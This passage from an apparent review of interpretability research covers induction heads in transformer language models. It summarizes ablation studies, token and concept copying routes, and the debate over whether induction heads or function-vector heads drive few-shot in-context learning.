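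### Building the heads in

In 2024, *In-Context Language Learning* found an order-2 head in a model trained on strings from random automata, not on natural text. The model used the arrangement with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, which made two tokens of context available before the matching step in layer 5.

The researchers also compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of other methods, using the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The transformer's predictions were closer to in-context counting of order 2 (0.21) than to the true distribution (0.36). They were closer still to those of a small MLP that combined the frequencies for orders 0, 1 and 2 (0.16). The researchers then trained other networks to read n-gram statistics from the models' internal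 vectors. These networks could recover relative frequencies, but not raw counts, more accurately from transformers than from other architectures. We would expect this if attention does the counting, because attention returns averages.

They then tested whether such heads help with natural text. They built heads with fixed attention that spread their weight evenly over all exact matches of one, two or three tokens, and used them to replace two layers of language models with 340 million parameters. The number of parameters stayed about the same, and training used 7 billion tokens. The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better:

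| Model | Without the heads | With the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 |
| RetNet (linear attention) | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| GLA (linear attention) | 15.65 | 15.24 |

The transformer improved the most, by 6.7%, although ordinary attention can represent all of these heads. Apparently, it had not learned all the useful exact matching from training at this scale. Longer matches mattered too, since GLA improved by only 0.7% with heads that matched a single token. We can't tell from this experiment whether much larger models, trained on far more text, still have this gap.

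*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives a model a special head for copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models copied random sequences better than standard ones, yet the rest of the network had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models. This suggests that standard models develop so many induction heads partly because no other component does the copying.

### Many heads share the work

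The constructions need one induction head, but pretrained models have several. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both parts of the 2022 definition of an induction head to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that 7 of the model's 1,024 heads met both.

Researchers measure how much a model depends on a head by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros or with its average output. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models, and the models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their advantage on repeated blocks of random tokens. Removing every induction head has a larger effect. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), this reduced Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences,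 while removing the same number of other heads did little. The model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance.

Even heads with low copying scores may contribute to copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first. Copying ability fell almost linearly, starting with the first heads removed.

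Some components act as backups for others. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small decides which of two names should complete a sentence. Removing all the heads that copied the correct name reduced the model's preference for that name by only 5%, because other heads took over. Induction heads may lack such backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports anecdotally that other heads don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads. If so, the induction heads that remain after an ablation were probably already contributing before it.

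More than one head can perform the first step of the circuit, too. In a small trained model, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* found three previous-token heads, each of which was enough on its own for at least one of the strongest induction heads to achieve above-chance accuracy. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from the pretrained model Pythia 1B and nine from OLMo 1B. Accuracy on an induction test fell from 4% to zero in Pythia and from 1% to zero in OLMo, as the two-layer construction predicts, while removing random heads did no harm. Because both models scored so low to begin with, this is weak evidence about how completely the ability depends on these heads.

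Copying also depends on MLPs, not only on attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head in small open models and, separately, the MLP in the same layer. Removing the MLP reduced the models' ability to complete a copied sequence about as much as removing the head, or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the drop was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head.

### Matching by meaning

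Unlike one-hot vectors, trained embeddings are dense (most coordinates are nonzero) and place related tokens close together. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *National* with and without a leading space. The two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.84 in the paper's model, whereas one-hot vectors would give 0. A head that compares trained embeddings will therefore give some weight to near matches.

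Attention heads can also make use of near matches. In 2022, Anthropic researchers found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed their test on random tokens and also helped with translation. While the model was writing a sentence in German, the head attended to the words that should come next in the English and French versions. Another head worked on lists in which each line was labeled by type, and one type was a month followed by an animal. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, even when they shared no words with the current line. Both heads do something more general than the construction, and exact copying is a special case of what they do.

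Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) show in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models copy tokens and meanings through largely separate sets of heads. They studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find heads that copy whole words, they used words made of several tokens, such as *waxwing*, which Llama 2 splits into *w*, *ax* and *wing*. They took a head's output from just before the second occurrence of the word and inserted it into a run where the word had not appeared earlier. If this made the word's second token more likely one step later, the head had probably carried information about the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on only the next token.

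When a model is about to copy *windowpane*, its token heads attend to *window*, the next token to be copied, while its concept heads attend to the end of the word, where models tend to store its meaning.

When Feucht and colleagues removed the top token heads from Llama 2, it could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing the top concept heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but didn't affect exact copying. It could still copy English words after either removal, because both types of head can do this. Results were similar for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 but less clear for Pythia.

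With 32 token heads removed, the models began to paraphrase. Asked to copy a sentence, Llama 2 kept the meaning but changed a preposition and moved phrases around. Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. This is strong evidence for two copying routes, because a model whose only route was damaged would be more likely to make random errors.

The concept heads also seem to represent meanings independently of language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama 2 translated *child* from Spanish to Italian. They then inserted those outputs into the model while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, and it answered with the Chinese word for *child*.

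A head may also use meaning, not only matching tokens, to select which earlier occurrence to copy from. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared a simple matching rule with heads that read from distant parts of novels. In about a tenth of cases, the heads were right and differed from the rule. In those cases, the occurrence they copied from usually shared no preceding token with the current passage and usually wasn't the most recent one, so the heads must have used some other information to select it.

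Other heads match the constructions more closely. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small, one that responds mainly when at least two tokens match and one that responds mainly to shorter matches. It also found a head in a later layer that mattered for two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses. A label such as "induction head" therefore describes what a head does on a particular test, and the head may do other things elsewhere.

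### How much in-context learning depends on induction

Researchers disagree about how important induction is for in-context learning, partly because they use "in-context learning" to mean two things. The 2022 Anthropic study measured how much the loss falls between early and late tokens. Other studies measure few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and the model must answer a new one.

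*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) presents some of the best evidence that induction matters for few-shot learning. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, removing a few induction heads reduced performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to near chance. On language tasks, the ablated models did little better with examples than without. Crosbie and Shutova also blocked only the attention from a token to the positions that induction relies on, leaving the rest of the head intact. This partly answers the objection that an ablated head may have had other functions.

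In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue that *function-vector heads* matter more than induction heads for in-context learning. The outputs of these heads represent the task. If we average the outputs over many prompts that ask for antonyms and add the result to a run without useful examples, the model tends to produce antonyms. To score a head, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, inserted the head's average output from correct prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

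One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors did not overlap. However, heads of one type usually scored higher than about 90% of all heads on the test for the other. Removing induction heads can therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

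Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by keeping the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and keeping the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot. But in models above 345 million parameters, the loss on late tokens depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models.

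This explains much of the conflict with the 2022 study, which measured the loss. Yin and Steinhardt's result conflicts more directly with that of Crosbie and Shutova, but Crosbie and Shutova tested different models, and some of their tasks involve repeating patterns, where copying should help most. Yin and Steinhardt's control also leaves in place any head that is strong at both, so if such heads use induction to work out the task, the experiment would miss that contribution.

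Induction heads could still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when the models' predictions most resemble those of a bigram or trigram model. Function-vector heads appear around step 16,000, and many of them were induction heads earlier. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that later became induction heads, and suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

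Şahin and colleagues tested this idea by discouraging copying during training. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one, they ignored the loss on every token that would complete a pair already seen in the context, 31.7% of all tokens. At the end of training, this model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the standard model's. In an earlier comparison, ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, so training on fewer tokens did not cause the drop.

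The researchers then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying from the prompt. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the standard model and 19.5% for the other. In some of these tasks, the correct answer appears in one of the examples, so copying can help. When they excluded those examples, the standard model scored 15.1% and the other 22.1%. Few-shot learning also emerged at about the same time in both models. These results are strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require induction heads to form suddenly. They are weaker evidence that induction plays no part, because the second model still developed some induction heads and both models had low scores.

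In the same experiment, the older measure, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, jumped suddenly while the standard model was training. The jump disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying can't predict, so the jump mainly reflected copying.

The answer also depends on what we count as induction. Some researchers describe function-vector heads as *symbolic* induction heads, which match the roles of tokens in a pattern instead of the tokens themselves. After examples like *dog cat dog*, such a head would apply the pattern ABA to new words. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2-2B. Without examples, the model completed 1% of ABA patterns and 11% of ABB patterns correctly. Adding a function vector raised these scores to 86% and 89%. With seven symbolic induction heads also removed, the ABB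 score stayed at 89% and the ABA score fell to 65%. The function vector could therefore replace the output of those heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA, which supports the idea that the two overlap.

Feucht and colleagues found a clearer separation between function-vector heads and concept heads in translation. Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads from another prompt changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning, whereas inserting those of concept heads changed the meaning but kept the language. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) similarly reports almost no overlap between the top 20 function-vector heads and the top 20 heads whose outputs represent a concept in the same way across prompt formats.

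How a model gets its layers also affects the balance. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared a standard 3-billion-parameter model with two alternatives trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One started with few layers and grew by duplicating some of them during training, and the other ran the same block of layers twice. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in both alternatives than in the standard model, although function-vector heads remained important. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads came from heads that already did induction when the network was shallow, so duplicating layers had also duplicated the circuit.
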